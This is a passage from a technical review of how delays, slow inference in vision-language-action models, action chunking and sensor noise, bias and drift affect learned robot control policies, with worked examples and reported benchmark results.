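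This rule also limits how long K has to be. In the WiFi data, a newer message had almost always replaced any message that took more than 80 ms. Ramstedt and colleagues treated longer delays as equal to the maximum and found no visible effect on performance.

When an older observation arrives after a newer one, discarding it loses nothing if each observation contains the full state, because of the Markov property. If observations are noisy or partial, the older one may still add information, such as an image of an object that is hidden in the newer one. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes filters that use such out-of-order observations to update an estimate of the state.

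Measuring the total delay doesn't require synchronized clocks. The policy's computer stamps each action with the time on its own clock. When the robot captures an observation, it attaches the stamp of the action it is applying at that moment. When the observation reaches the computer, the computer looks up that stamp in its list of past actions. Splitting the total delay into an observation part and an action part does require synchronized clocks.

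Sometimes the delay is random and the policy can't measure it. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), the policy handles this by sending a table of actions, with a row for each of several possible arrival times.

Ramstedt and colleagues tested the augmented state on simulated walking and running robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On their simplest task, with an action delay of just one step, SAC performed almost at random when it received only the observation, but it learned the task when given the augmented state. They also built a version of SAC that uses the fact that an action can't affect any observation until the total delay has passed. This version learned much better than plain SAC under WiFi delays, although both used the augmented state. Restoring the Markov property makes a good policy possible but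 doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and none of the algorithms could control the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, under those delays.

A delay hides the state only temporarily, so training can use observations that arrive later. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) uses them to estimate the hidden state and gives this estimate to the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training. The policy still learns from what it could observe at the time.

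### How much delay a controller can tolerate

A stick balanced upright on a cart is a standard example of a control loop that delay can make unstable. Let θ be the stick's angle from the vertical in radians. For small angles,

θ″ = 10 θ − u

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and u is the effect of moving the cart. The term 10 θ is gravity, which pulls harder the further the stick leans. The value 10 fits a uniform stick about 1.5 m long. The controller responds to the angle and to the angular velocity θ′:

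u = 110 θ + 20 θ′

With no delay, this gives θ″ = −100 θ − 20 θ′, and a leaning stick released from rest returns to the vertical within about half a second without swinging past it.

Now let the angle and velocity reach the controller τ seconds late. The longest tolerable delay is the one at which a swing exactly sustains itself, neither growing nor dying out. For a swing with frequency ω, in radians per second, this takes two conditions:

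1. **Size.** The correction has to be as large as the swing requires, so √(110² + (20ω)²) = ω² + 10. The solution is ω ≈ 20.2, or about three swings per second. Engineers call this frequency the gain crossover.
2. **Timing.** Because the controller also uses the velocity, its correction runs ahead of the angle by arctan(20ω/110), which is about 75 degrees. This lead is the phase margin. A delay of τ holds the correction back by an angle of ωτ, and the swing sustains itself when the delay has used up the whole lead.

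The lead is 1.305 radians, so τ = 1.305/20.2 ≈ 0.065 s. With any delay above about 65 ms, the swings grow until the stick falls. The image path that Wu and colleagues measured takes about twice as long.

The stick itself allows much more delay than that. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) shows that a proportional-derivative controller, which is any controller that combines angle and angular velocity in this way, can balance a uniform stick only if the stick is longer than (3/4)gτ², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the stick above, this means τ < √(2/10) ≈ 0.447 s.

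The limit comes from two conflicting requirements on the velocity gain V, the number that multiplies θ′. Near the limit, V has to exceed 10τ so that the velocity term outweighs the late response to the angle, which makes the swing grow. V also has to stay below 1/τ + 5τ, or the late response to the velocity outweighs the stick's inertia. V can meet both requirements only if 5τ² < 1, which gives the same limit of 0.447 s.

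A controller right at this limit would be impractical because the smallest error in its gains would make it fail. The equations of Kovacs and colleagues imply that a controller for this stick can tolerate a 10% error in its angle gain only if the delay is below about 290 ms. The next table compares the original gains with softer ones.

| | Stiff controller | Soft controller |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on angle and velocity | 110 and 20 | 13 and 4.5 |
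| Time constant of recovery, without delay | 0.1 s | 1.2 s |
| Lean under the same steady push | 0.1° | 3.3° |
| Longest tolerable delay | 65 ms | 271 ms |

In a simulator without delay, the stiff controller is better on both counts, and a reward for staying upright would favour it. Training therefore tends to produce fast reactions that remove most of the system's tolerance for delay. The soft controller would tolerate the 127 ms delay in Wu and colleagues' work, but training without delay does little to favour it.

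People face the same limit. Kovacs and colleagues asked 27 volunteers to balance a simulated stick with a computer mouse and added delay in steps of 50 ms. The length of the shortest stick they could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts. The formula also explains why a 15 cm pencil is so hard to balance on a fingertip. The delay must stay below about 143 ms, and *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 80 to 220 ms for the human delay in this task.

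Many robot tasks tolerate longer delays because nothing falls over during the delay. The earlier policy moves a hand towards an object at 4 m/s for every metre of distance. If the hand follows its speed command exactly, the loop is stable for delays up to (π/2)/4 ≈ 0.39 s. With a delay of 127 ms, the hand overshoots slightly and then settles.

### A known delay in a deterministic world

The 0.447 s limit applies to controllers that use the late angle and velocity without correcting for the delay. A policy can do better if the delay is known exactly, the world is deterministic and the policy has a correct model of it. It can then compute the exact current state from the last observation and the commands issued since.

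This method, which Walsh and colleagues call Model Based Simulation, passes the computed state to a policy designed for the problem without delay. They prove that it solves the planning problem exactly in a finite deterministic world, without the exponential growth in states. They tested it in a simulated W-shaped maze with its exit at the top of the central branch. The method quickly reached the best possible score at every delay they tried, up to 10 steps. Memoryless learners had trouble finding the central branch and went back and forth between the outer ones. At long delays, even the best of them did worse than random moves.

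The stiff controller can be rescued in the same way. With a delay of 100 ms, the stick's current angle is

θ(t) = 1.05 θ(t − 0.1) + 0.102 θ′(t − 0.1) − (effect of the commands issued in the last 0.1 s)

and a similar formula gives the velocity. A controller that uses these predictions behaves as if there were no delay, although the same gains fail at 65 ms without them. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* describes this kind of controller, called predictor feedback, as a model of human balancing. Its weighted sum over recent commands does the same job as the list of past actions in the augmented state.

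So a known delay need not, in principle, reduce performance once the loop is running, and a policy trained on the true state needs no retraining. Performance can still suffer at the start. Under action delay, the stick moves for the first τ seconds under the commands already in the queue. If the queue is empty, a stick starting at rest more than doubles its lean in 0.447 s. Under observation delay, the policy needs the initial state to avoid a similar loss of performance.

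The method can tolerate some randomness. When Walsh and colleagues made each move in the maze go in the wrong direction 30% of the time, prediction still did about as well as planning with the full augmented state, which allows for every possible outcome. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker. If the probability of an unexpected outcome at each step is at most δ, the loss is at most γδR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 9% of the largest possible total reward when γ = 0.9 and 99% when γ = 0.99.

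On an unstable system, errors grow during the delay. If the observed state is slightly wrong, or something bumps the stick just after the sensors measure it, the prediction error can grow by a factor of up to e^(√10 × τ) over a delay of τ seconds. This factor is about 1.4 for a delay of 100 ms, 4 for 447 ms and 24 for one second. The policy can't infer the bump from the old observation and the commands, so it can't begin to correct for it until a newer measurement arrives.

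## Delay from slow inference in vision-language-action models

A VLA commonly takes 50 to 250 ms to compute an action from a camera image, so even a perfect image is out of date by the time the action is ready. This inference delay adds to the camera and motor latencies, which were about 66 ms on Wu and colleagues' robot.

The computation has two main stages. First, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction. Then an action network turns random numbers into a sequence of robot actions, refining them over several passes. In *πR²*, Park and Tulsiani (2026) report about 60 ms for the first stage and about 80 ms for four refinement passes, using NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on a workstation graphics card. Wu and colleagues cut π0.5 from ten passes to two, which reduced its inference time from 61.6 to 22.0 ms. The speed-up was less than fivefold because the first stage still has to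 run once.

Delay depends as much on the hardware and the network connection as on the model. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They range from 3 ms on a local data-centre processor to 273 ms on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. The estimate is 31 ms for a desktop graphics card and 53 ms for a small onboard computer.

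### How action chunks hide and worsen the delay

A robot that operates at 20 control steps per second needs an action every 50 ms, so a model that takes 100 ms to run can't compute each action from a new image. Instead, the model can predict several actions per run, called an action chunk. K is the number of actions the model predicts, and H is the number the robot executes before it switches to a newer chunk.

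Chunks hide the delay well in a static scene. But every action in a chunk depends on the same image, so the later actions use older information about any moving objects. With H = 5 at 20 steps per second, the fifth action would depend on an image 200 ms old even if inference were instant. Longer chunks are common. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), the standard setup for π0.5 executed 25 actions at 50 steps per second, so the last action came 480 ms after the first.

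### Synchronous, lazy and continuous execution

Wen and colleagues compare three execution modes, which differ in when the robot requests a new chunk and what it does until the chunk arrives. L is the inference latency in control steps.

- In synchronous execution, the robot executes H actions, then holds its position for L steps while the model runs on a new image. It then executes the first H actions of the new chunk.
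- In lazy asynchronous execution, the model starts when L of the H actions remain, so the new chunk arrives just as they run out. The robot skips the first L actions of the new chunk, whose time has passed, and executes the next H.
- In continuous asynchronous execution, the model starts again as soon as it finishes. The robot skips the first L actions of each chunk and executes the next L while the model runs again, so H = L.

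The average staleness follows from counting steps. In the first two modes, the first action takes place L steps after the image and the last one L + H − 1 steps after it, for an average of

(H − 1)/2 + L

In continuous execution, the ages run from L to 2L − 1 steps, for an average of

(3L − 1)/2

With H = 5 and L = 2 at 20 steps per second, the inference latency is 100 ms. The first formula gives 4 steps (200 ms), and the second gives 2.5 steps (125 ms).

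| H = 5, L = 2, 50 ms steps | Synchronous | Lazy | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average staleness | 200 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms |
| Pause per chunk | 100 ms | none | none |
| Time between requests | 350 ms | 250 ms | 100 ms |
| Longest wait after an event | 450 ms | 350 ms | 200 ms |

The last row shows the longest time from an event to the first action that could respond to it. If a cup starts to slide just after the camera takes an image, the robot has to wait for the next image and then for the model to run. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time VLAs has mostly improved smoothness between chunks and often overlooked this reaction time.

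Continuous execution uses the most recent images in this example, but it runs the model ten times per second, compared with four for lazy execution. Its advantage shrinks as the model gets slower, and at L = 5 the two schedules are identical.

### VLALagBench

To measure what inference delay costs, Wen and colleagues added moving targets to LIBERO, the test suite with static scenes. They chose it because the public versions of the models nearly always succeed there when nothing moves, which makes it easier to attribute later failures to motion and latency. Each target travels at constant speed around a closed, roughly elliptical path. There are four tasks:

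- release: drop a package of cream cheese into a moving basket;
- set-down: place a bowl on a moving plate;
- grasping: pick a bowl off a moving cabinet and put it on a stationary plate;
- drawer: pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

The three models are π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2. Target speeds range from 0.001 to 0.2 m/s. Latencies range from 0 to 250 ms in steps of 50 ms, although GR00T ran only at 0, 100 and 200 ms. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts of up to 600 actions each. Pauses don't count towards the limit, so a slow model doesn't fail by running out of time.

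When π0.5 ran synchronously and targets moved at 0.1 m/s, 100 ms of latency cut set-down success from 71.5% to 40.5% and grasping success from 86.5% to 74.0%. Each figure comes from 200 attempts and has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 percentage points, so both drops are well beyond what chance would explain. On nearly static targets, even 200 ms of latency changed success by only a few points.

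Even with no latency, set-down success fell from 93.5% on a nearly static plate to 71.5% on one moving at 0.1 m/s. The policies had learned from demonstrations with static objects, so part of the drop comes from motion that was absent from their training data. But training on moving objects doesn't remove the effect of latency. DynamicVLA had such training, and its success at releasing a can into a moving box fell to 50% at a box speed of 0.21 m/s. With a synchronous latency of 240 ms, it fell to 50% at 0.13 m/s.

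*MotionForge* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 40 simulated tasks with moving objects. The simulated world normally keeps moving for as long as the model actually takes to compute. Freezing the world during inference raised mean success rates by 21.7 to 27.5 percentage points.

### Stale images and pauses

Synchronous execution makes the robot act on old images and stop repeatedly. Lazy execution has the same average staleness but no stops, so comparing the two shows the effect of the pauses. On the release task, with the basket moving at 0.1 m/s and a 200 ms delay, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised the success rate of π0.5 from 48.5% to 81.5% and that of MolmoAct2 from 57% to 92%. Most of the loss on this task therefore came from the pauses. The arm moves at nearly the same speed however fast the target is. Stopping after every five actions lowered its average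 approach speed by 34%, so it fell behind the basket.

Old images do more harm when a task needs precision. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, while the basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide. At 0.1 m/s, an extra 200 ms of staleness shifts the target by 2 cm, which is two-thirds of the bowl's tolerance but matters little for the basket. With a latency of 50 ms, continuous execution has an average staleness of 50 ms, compared with 100 ms for synchronous execution with an instant model. The fresher images raised set-down success at 0.125 m/s from 51.5% to 70.0%.

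Asynchronous execution can itself reduce success. With a 250 ms delay, it lowered π0.5's release success on nearly static targets from 93% to 76%, while synchronous execution stayed at 91%. The targets barely moved, so outdated target positions can't explain the drop. In the asynchronous modes, the robot executed the sixth to tenth actions of each chunk rather than the first five, and those later actions may be less accurate predictions.

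### Predicting success from target speed

Latency makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let S₀(v) be the success rate at target speed v in synchronous execution with no latency. The success rate in another configuration X is then approximately

S_X(v) ≈ S₀(λv), with λ = 1 + a × (s_X − s₀)/s₀ + b × I/H

Here s_X and s₀ are the average staleness with and without the latency, and I is the number of steps the robot pauses per H actions. The coefficients a and b measure how much stale images and pauses, respectively, reduce a policy's performance on a given task.

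For set-down with π0.5, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A synchronous latency of 100 ms doubles the staleness from two steps to four and adds two steps of pause per five actions, so λ = 1 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 1.46. With this latency, set-down on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s should be about as hard as on one moving at 0.146 m/s with no latency.

| Model and coefficient | Release | Set-down | Grasping | Drawer |
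|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, stale images (a) | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| π0.5, pauses (b) | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 1.41 |
| MolmoAct2, stale images (a) | −0.09 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| MolmoAct2, pauses (b) | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 1.37 |
| GR00T N1.7, stale images (a) | 2.48 | −1.00 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| GR00T N1.7, pauses (b) | 1.31 | 3.65 | −0.37 | 1.19 |

To test the formula, Wen and colleagues fitted a and b to the results at 0, 100 and 200 ms, then predicted the results at 50, 150 and 250 ms. The root-mean-square error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Random variation between attempts alone would produce an error of about 4 points, so the formula predicts π0.5's results well, at least on these four tasks.

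The formula that treats latency as extra speed doesn't work for GR00T N1.7, because it can't describe a policy that improves with speed. The coefficient of −1.00 for set-down would mean that older images help. The likely cause is that this model is very sensitive to where the target starts. When the targets started at new places along their paths, the model succeeded in only 56% of set-down attempts with a nearly static plate and no latency, and it did better with the fastest plates.

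The coefficients also depend on more than the task. Pauses hardly affected π0.5's grasping, but in a second simulator they were the main thing that hurt DynamicVLA's grasping, with b = 1.37.

Where the formula fits, it can help an engineer choose an execution mode for a particular computer and network. The computer and network can also make a large difference themselves. For set-down at 0.075 m/s, π0.5 reached 95.0% at the latency of a nearby server with a desktop graphics card (about 38 ms), but at most 41.5% at the latency of a slow cloud server (about 218 ms).

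### The real-robot test

Wen and colleagues also ran MolmoAct2 on an SO-101, a small robot arm, at 30 steps per second with H = 16. Inference took a median of 209 ms, and they delayed each chunk until the latency reached a fixed 267, 367 or 467 ms. A motor used a transparent wire to pull the target along a 30 cm line. In two tasks the robot had to grasp a moving bag or case, and in the other two it had to drop the bag into a moving bowl or onto a moving plate.

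When the targets stood still, the robot succeeded in all five attempts at every latency. When the targets moved at 0.02 m/s, raising the latency from 267 to 467 ms reduced successful grasps of the small bag from three in five attempts to none, and successful releases into the bowl from five to three. At 0.05 m/s and 267 ms, release into the bowl succeeded twice with synchronous, four times with lazy and five times with continuous execution.

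These results agree with the simulations, but five attempts per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect. If latency made no difference to grasping the small bag, all three successes would still fall at the shorter latency by chance about one time in twelve. The experiment also included no test of the arm near zero latency, so it can't show how much the first 267 ms reduced the success rate.

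### Real-time chunking

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but consecutive chunks may follow incompatible paths. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle, while the new one, computed from a later image, takes it underneath. Switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two chunks sends it into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking (RTC), the method of Black and colleagues, makes each new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that refine random numbers into actions, and it needs no retraining:

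1. The program starts the model on a new observation while the robot continues with the old chunk. It estimates the latency, L steps, as the longest of the last few runs.
2. The robot will execute the next L old actions whatever the model computes, so the program treats them as the fixed beginning of the new chunk.
3. During each refinement pass, a correction pulls the new chunk towards the old one. The pull is strongest for the fixed actions, weakens over the rest of the overlap and is zero beyond the end of the old chunk.
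4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips its first L actions and executes the ones after them.

For example, with a chunk of 16 actions and a latency of four steps, the program might fix the first four actions, guide the next seven and leave the last five free. The technique resembles inpainting in image editing, where software fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings.

Black and colleagues tested RTC with π0.5 on a two-armed robot at 50 steps per second. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. They added 100 or 200 ms to a baseline latency of about 120 ms. The added latency did not reduce RTC's throughput (the share of the task completed per unit of time), but synchronous execution slowed steadily. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate under the added latency until the robot's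 protective stop cut in.

This is good evidence that RTC removes the harm from pauses and jerks, but weaker evidence about stale images, because shirts, cables and candles mostly stay still until the robot moves them. RTC also isn't always the best way to join chunks. Wu and colleagues compared six execution methods on folding a garment, and a simpler method called Temporal Smoothing outperformed RTC and the others that need no retraining.

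### Simulating the delay in training

RTC's correction takes computing time, which raised the model's run from 76 to 97 ms in those tests. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, avoid this by teaching the model to continue a chunk:

1. For each training example, the program draws a random delay of L steps.
2. It gives the model the first L actions of the demonstration exactly as recorded, and adds noise to the rest.
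3. The model learns to recover only the later actions, from the observation and the first L actions.
4. On the robot, the actions it has yet to execute during inference take the place of the recorded ones.

In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, this version beat the original RTC at delays of two steps or more, and the gap widened up to four steps, the longest delay tested. It did very slightly worse at delays of zero and one step. On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, the two versions had similar success and speed, and both were faster than synchronous execution. Total latency was 108 ms for this version and 135 ms for the original. The engineer has to choose a range of training delays in advance, and the range for the robot was 0 to 200 ms.

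The simulated delay mainly teaches the model to fit its plan to actions it can no longer change. It doesn't provide a newer image, so the model must still predict actions several steps after the image it has, as in ordinary chunk training.

Agouzoul tested both versions at longer delays on LIBERO, using a small VLA called SmolVLA. The original RTC's success rate fell from about 75% with no delay to 20% at a delay of 20 steps. The training-time version, trained with simulated delays of up to eight steps, fell from about 60% to 25% over the same range. Only the robot and whatever it touches move in LIBERO, so the main error in the old observations was the position of the robot's own arm. SmolVLA's chunks have 50 actions, so these results may not carry over to models with shorter chunks.

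### Fresh joint readings with older images

Park and Tulsiani's method, πR², updates the two kinds of observation at different rates, because joint readings take far less time to process than images:

1. The vision-language model runs in the background, and the program stores its latest output.
2. The action network uses that stored output together with a fresh joint reading at every run.
3. The program keeps a queue of partly refined actions, with the nearest ones almost finished and the furthest ones still random. One pass refines the whole queue and finishes the next few actions.
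4. In training, the program makes the image information late by a random number of steps and tells the network how late it is. On the robot, the network receives the measured age instead.

With GR00T N1.7, the robot acted on a new joint reading every 40 ms and replanned about four times as often as with the original model. Success was up to 23% higher in simulation and up to 30% higher on real robots than with the strongest alternative. In one of the simulated tasks, turning a cube in a robot hand, the policies received the state directly instead of images.

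### Events after the image

None of these methods gives the model visual information about events after the latest image it has processed. With RTC and 200 ms of added latency, the delay was about 16 steps of 20 ms. If an object moves just after an image is taken, the next image comes at least 16 steps later and the actions based on it take another 16, so the robot may not respond for 640 ms or more. Training-time RTC shortens this wait only to the extent that it makes the model faster. πR² can respond sooner to a slip or collision that changes the joint readings, but an object that moves without touching the robot shows up only in the images.

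Faster motion doesn't solve this either. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) moves the arm faster along the path that the model planned. On LIBERO's static tasks, with an inference latency of about 150 ms, this raised π0.5's throughput by 33% over the best alternative. On moving targets, it beat synchronous execution by 38% but did only about as well as ordinary asynchronous execution at normal speed.

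To respond sooner, the robot needs newer images and a network fast enough to use them. A2C2, one of the methods in Agouzoul's comparison, adds a small network that uses the latest observation to adjust the large model's planned action at every control step. At a delay of 20 steps, A2C2 succeeded in about 58% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 10 to 12% for plain asynchronous execution. However, Agouzoul's test gave the small network a current observation at every step, so the result doesn't include camera delay.

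## Noise, bias and drift

A measurement can arrive on time and still be wrong. The harm depends on the size of the error and how the error changes between control steps. For example, a robot hand may cope well with a 1 cm error that changes randomly at each step, but miss its target every time if the error is a constant 1 cm.

### Types of measurement error

Robot sensors commonly produce six types of error:

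- Independent noise has zero mean, and its value at one step gives no information about the next. The flicker in a depth camera's distance to a motionless wall is close to this.
- Time-correlated noise also has zero mean, but each value resembles the one before. Object trackers that smooth their output produce it, because neighbouring outputs share most of their input.
- Per-episode bias, the constant error, often comes from calibration. If a camera sits 5 mm to the left of where the software assumes, every object position is off by 5 mm.
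- Drift can come from small errors that accumulate. A gyroscope measures turning speed, and a program adds up the readings to get an angle. An error of 0.01 degrees per second becomes 0.6 degrees after a minute.
- Outliers are rare, very large errors. A camera-based tracker produces them when a finger covers the object and the software starts following the finger.
- Quantization is rounding to the nearest value that the sensor can report. The touch-sensing glove in *DexMani* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports pressure as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

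In a simulator, noise and bias can differ only in when the program draws the random number. *DexMani* draws new joint-angle noise at every observation, but it shifts the simulated camera by up to 4 cm only when an episode starts.

Noise can also turn into bias inside the sensor pipeline. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, locate their camera at the start of each run from ten images of a marker next to the robot hand. The noise differs between the images, but any error left in the result shifts every object position for the rest of the run. Their tracker discards a position as an outlier if its depth differs from the measured depth by more than 8 cm, or if the object seems to have jumped more than 6 cm since the last frame, so a 5 cm error can pass both checks.

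### Velocity from noisy positions

Programs often compute velocity by subtracting consecutive positions and dividing by the time between them. Suppose a sensor measures position 100 times per second, with independent noise of 1 mm (standard deviation). The noise in the difference between two readings is √2 × 1 mm ≈ 1.41 mm. Dividing by 0.01 s gives velocity noise of about 0.14 m/s, so a motionless hand appears to jitter at about the speed of a slow reach. Faster sampling increases the velocity noise, and at 1,000 readings per second the same position noise produces about 1.4 m/s.

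A constant bias cancels in the subtraction, so the velocity is correct even though the position is wrong. Time-correlated noise partly cancels. One of the noise models in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) has a correlation of 0.78 between consecutive errors, which would make the velocity noise in this example 0.066 m/s. If the sensor quantizes position to whole millimetres, a hand moving steadily at 2 cm/s appears to stand still for four steps and then move at 10 cm/s for one.

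An engineer can also leave velocities out of the observation, as Pei and colleagues do, and use a network with memory that can draw on past positions instead.

### Averaging several readings

Averaging the last eight readings cuts independent noise to 1/√8, or about 35%, of its original size. Noise with a correlation of 0.78 between consecutive readings falls only to about 76%. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is the same in all eight readings. It also adds delay. At 100 readings per second, the readings in the average are between 0 and 70 ms old, so the average describes the position 35 ms ago.

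For a moving object, the delay can easily cost more than the averaging gains. An object moving at 0.5 m/s travels 17.5 mm in 35 ms, while the averaging removed less than 1 mm of noise. With 1 mm of noise, the total error falls only if

0.35² + (35 ms × v)² < 1²

with distances in millimetres, which means a speed v below about 2.7 cm/s. Above that speed, the raw readings are better unless the program also corrects for the lag.

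Filtering is more useful when the policy trains with the same filter. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to push pegs into tight holes using fingertip force readings. At each step, the filter adds 25% of the new reading to 75% of the previous output. This cuts independent noise to about 38% of its original level and makes the signal three steps old on average, which is 200 ms if the filter runs at the policy's 15 steps per second. In simulation with a square peg, the filter raised success at the end of training from 35% to 56%. With a separate change to how the policy explores already in place, the filter raised success from 78% to 84%.

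### Random errors and adversarial errors

Random errors don't depend on what would hurt the policy, whereas an adversarial perturbation is the error, among all those allowed, that reduces the policy's reward the most. An adversary can push a hand left 20 times in a row on every try, but random noise that is equally likely to push it left or right at each step does so about once in a million tries.

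Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe this setting as a state-adversarial decision process. It adds to the ordinary MDP a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the policy in place of the true state s. The next state still depends on s. Training with random noise maximizes the average reward over the noise, whereas here the policy maximizes its reward under the worst choice from B(s). Under this objective, a policy that chooses randomly can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the reward lost to the adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within B(s), and they penalize that change in training. With γ = 0.9, the constant is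 182 times the largest reward per step, while the total reward can't exceed 10 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities barely change. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead trains the policy against a second network that learns to choose the harmful observations.

Ordinary sensor errors aren't adversarial, so preparing for the worst case can make a policy more cautious than it needs to be. But a constant bias resembles an adversary in that it pushes the robot in the same direction at every step.

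### Why bias does more harm than noise

Suppose a hand moves towards an object and closes a tenth of the observed gap at each step. If the observed position has a constant 10 mm bias, the hand settles 10 mm from the object, where the observed gap is zero. If the position instead has independent noise of 10 mm, each error moves the hand by only a tenth as much, and later steps undo most of that. The hand wanders around the correct position with a standard deviation of

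10 mm × √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 2.3 mm

With a correlation of 0.78 between consecutive errors, the errors move the hand by about 5.5 mm. A slower hand that closes a twentieth of the gap per step averages over more readings, so independent noise moves it by only 1.6 mm. The bias still moves it by 10 mm, and the hand takes about 14 steps instead of 7 to close half the gap.

The robot's own mass also filters out fast noise, but not a constant error. When a force pushes a mass back and forth, doubling the frequency cuts the movement to a quarter. Rapid noise in the commands may therefore heat the motors and wear the gears without moving the arm much.

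Zero-mean noise is still harmful when it is large. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) added independent noise to a simulated robot's joint angles, position and orientation. In the last 400 of 2,000 training episodes, the success rate was 98.7% without noise, 86.7% at a noise level of 0.05, 62.0% at 0.1 and 32.8% at 0.2. Averaging also can't help when a decision depends on a single reading, as when a gripper closes as soon as the object seems close enough.

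Some policies tolerate more noise than they were trained with. *Play2Perfect* (2026) trained assembly policies with position noise of 1 cm and rotation noise of 5 degrees, and in simulation they tolerated noise beyond both values. Screwing in a table leg was the most sensitive of the four tasks. On the real robot, 18 of 60 attempts failed. The team could tell when the tracker had lost the object completely, but not whether smaller tracking errors had contributed to the other failures.

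### Noise and offsets in two-part assembly

Pei and colleagues compared noise and bias directly. Their 22-joint robot hand has to fit two parts together without a second hand or a fixture. The tasks are putting a cap on a bottle, a plunger into a syringe and a cap on a marker pen. The policy has memory and receives the joint angles and an estimated position and axis direction for each part.

They trained the policies in simulation and drew new position noise of 1 cm per axis at every step. The list of randomized settings includes no constant offset in the objects' positions. They then tested the policies in simulation in two ways:

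- independent noise with a standard deviation of up to 3 cm;
- the usual 1 cm of noise plus a constant offset of up to 3 cm for the whole episode.

Each policy's score was its total reward for bringing the parts together. A policy that received only joint angles, without estimates of the objects' positions, served as a baseline for measuring how much those estimates add to the score.

| Marker task | Reward |
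|---|---|
| Normal training conditions | 1,280.1 |
| Independent noise of 3 cm | 963.7 |
| Constant offset of 3 cm, plus 1 cm of noise | 670.9 |
| Policy without object positions | 338.0 |

The typical error per axis in the offset test was at most √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 cm, compared with 3 cm in the noise test. This difference is too small to explain why the reward fell by nearly half with the offset but only by a quarter with the noise. However, the policy had trained with noise and not with offsets, so the results don't show how much of the larger drop came from the error being constant and how much from it being unfamiliar. Testing a policy trained with offsets would help to separate the two effects.

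On the Syringe task, large offsets in the object positions reduced the reward below that of a policy given no object positions. When the fingers are wrapped around the parts, the joint angles already indicate a good deal about where the parts are, and Pei and colleagues suspect that the memory of past joint angles explains much of the policies' tolerance to noise.

On the real hand, the policies completed 15, 17 and 16 of 20 attempts at the three tasks. So training with noise alone was good enough for a system that measured its camera's position before each run. Pei and colleagues didn't add offsets on the real hand, so it isn't clear how much calibration error the system could tolerate.

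### Detecting a bias through contact or a second sensor

More readings from the same sensor don't reveal a constant bias. Malili points out that until the gripper touches the object, a policy that receives the object's position with a 10 mm offset gets exactly the same inputs as it would if the object really were at the offset position. Memory of earlier inputs therefore can't help the policy distinguish the two cases before contact.

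Contact can show whether a position reading is biased. If a peg meets solid material where the hole should be, the assumed position is wrong, and the direction of the force may indicate which way to move. Ma and colleagues tested this on a real robot with a hexagonal peg and a clearance of 0.02 mm. They gave the policies hole positions that were off by up to 3 mm and compared policies with and without force readings.

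| Shift in the hole's position | Without force readings | With force readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 mm | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| 2–3 mm | 7 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| All attempts | 31 of 45 | 38 of 45 |

The overall difference could still be luck, since a gap this large would appear about one time in seven if force readings made no difference. The evidence for force feedback is stronger in the tests without an added shift, where it raised successes from 45 to 75 of 80 attempts across four peg shapes. Some of those extra successes may also come from correcting a bias. A person recorded the hole's position by guiding the robot by hand, and with a clearance of 0.02 mm, even a small error in that record matters.

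In a more direct test of the correction, Ma and colleagues shifted a simulated hole by 2 mm along both horizontal axes and started the peg from 36 places. After 150 steps, the policy with force readings had brought the peg an average of 4.96 mm closer to the true hole, compared with 1.98 mm for the policy without them. Both policies still had some success with a shifted hole, probably because training had included per-episode bias and so rewarded searching around the assumed position. *FORGE* (2024) earlier found that force sensing helps a robot recover from position errors of up to 5 mm, although large errors may require a longer search.

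A second sensor can also help before the task fails. *BayesContact* (2026) estimates an object's position and orientation (its pose) from a depth camera and a contact sensor. It simulates what each sensor would measure for different possible poses, then gives more weight to those whose simulated measurements match both sensors' readings. This works because the two sensors are unlikely to share a bias. If two cameras' measurements differ by 5 mm, at least one is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

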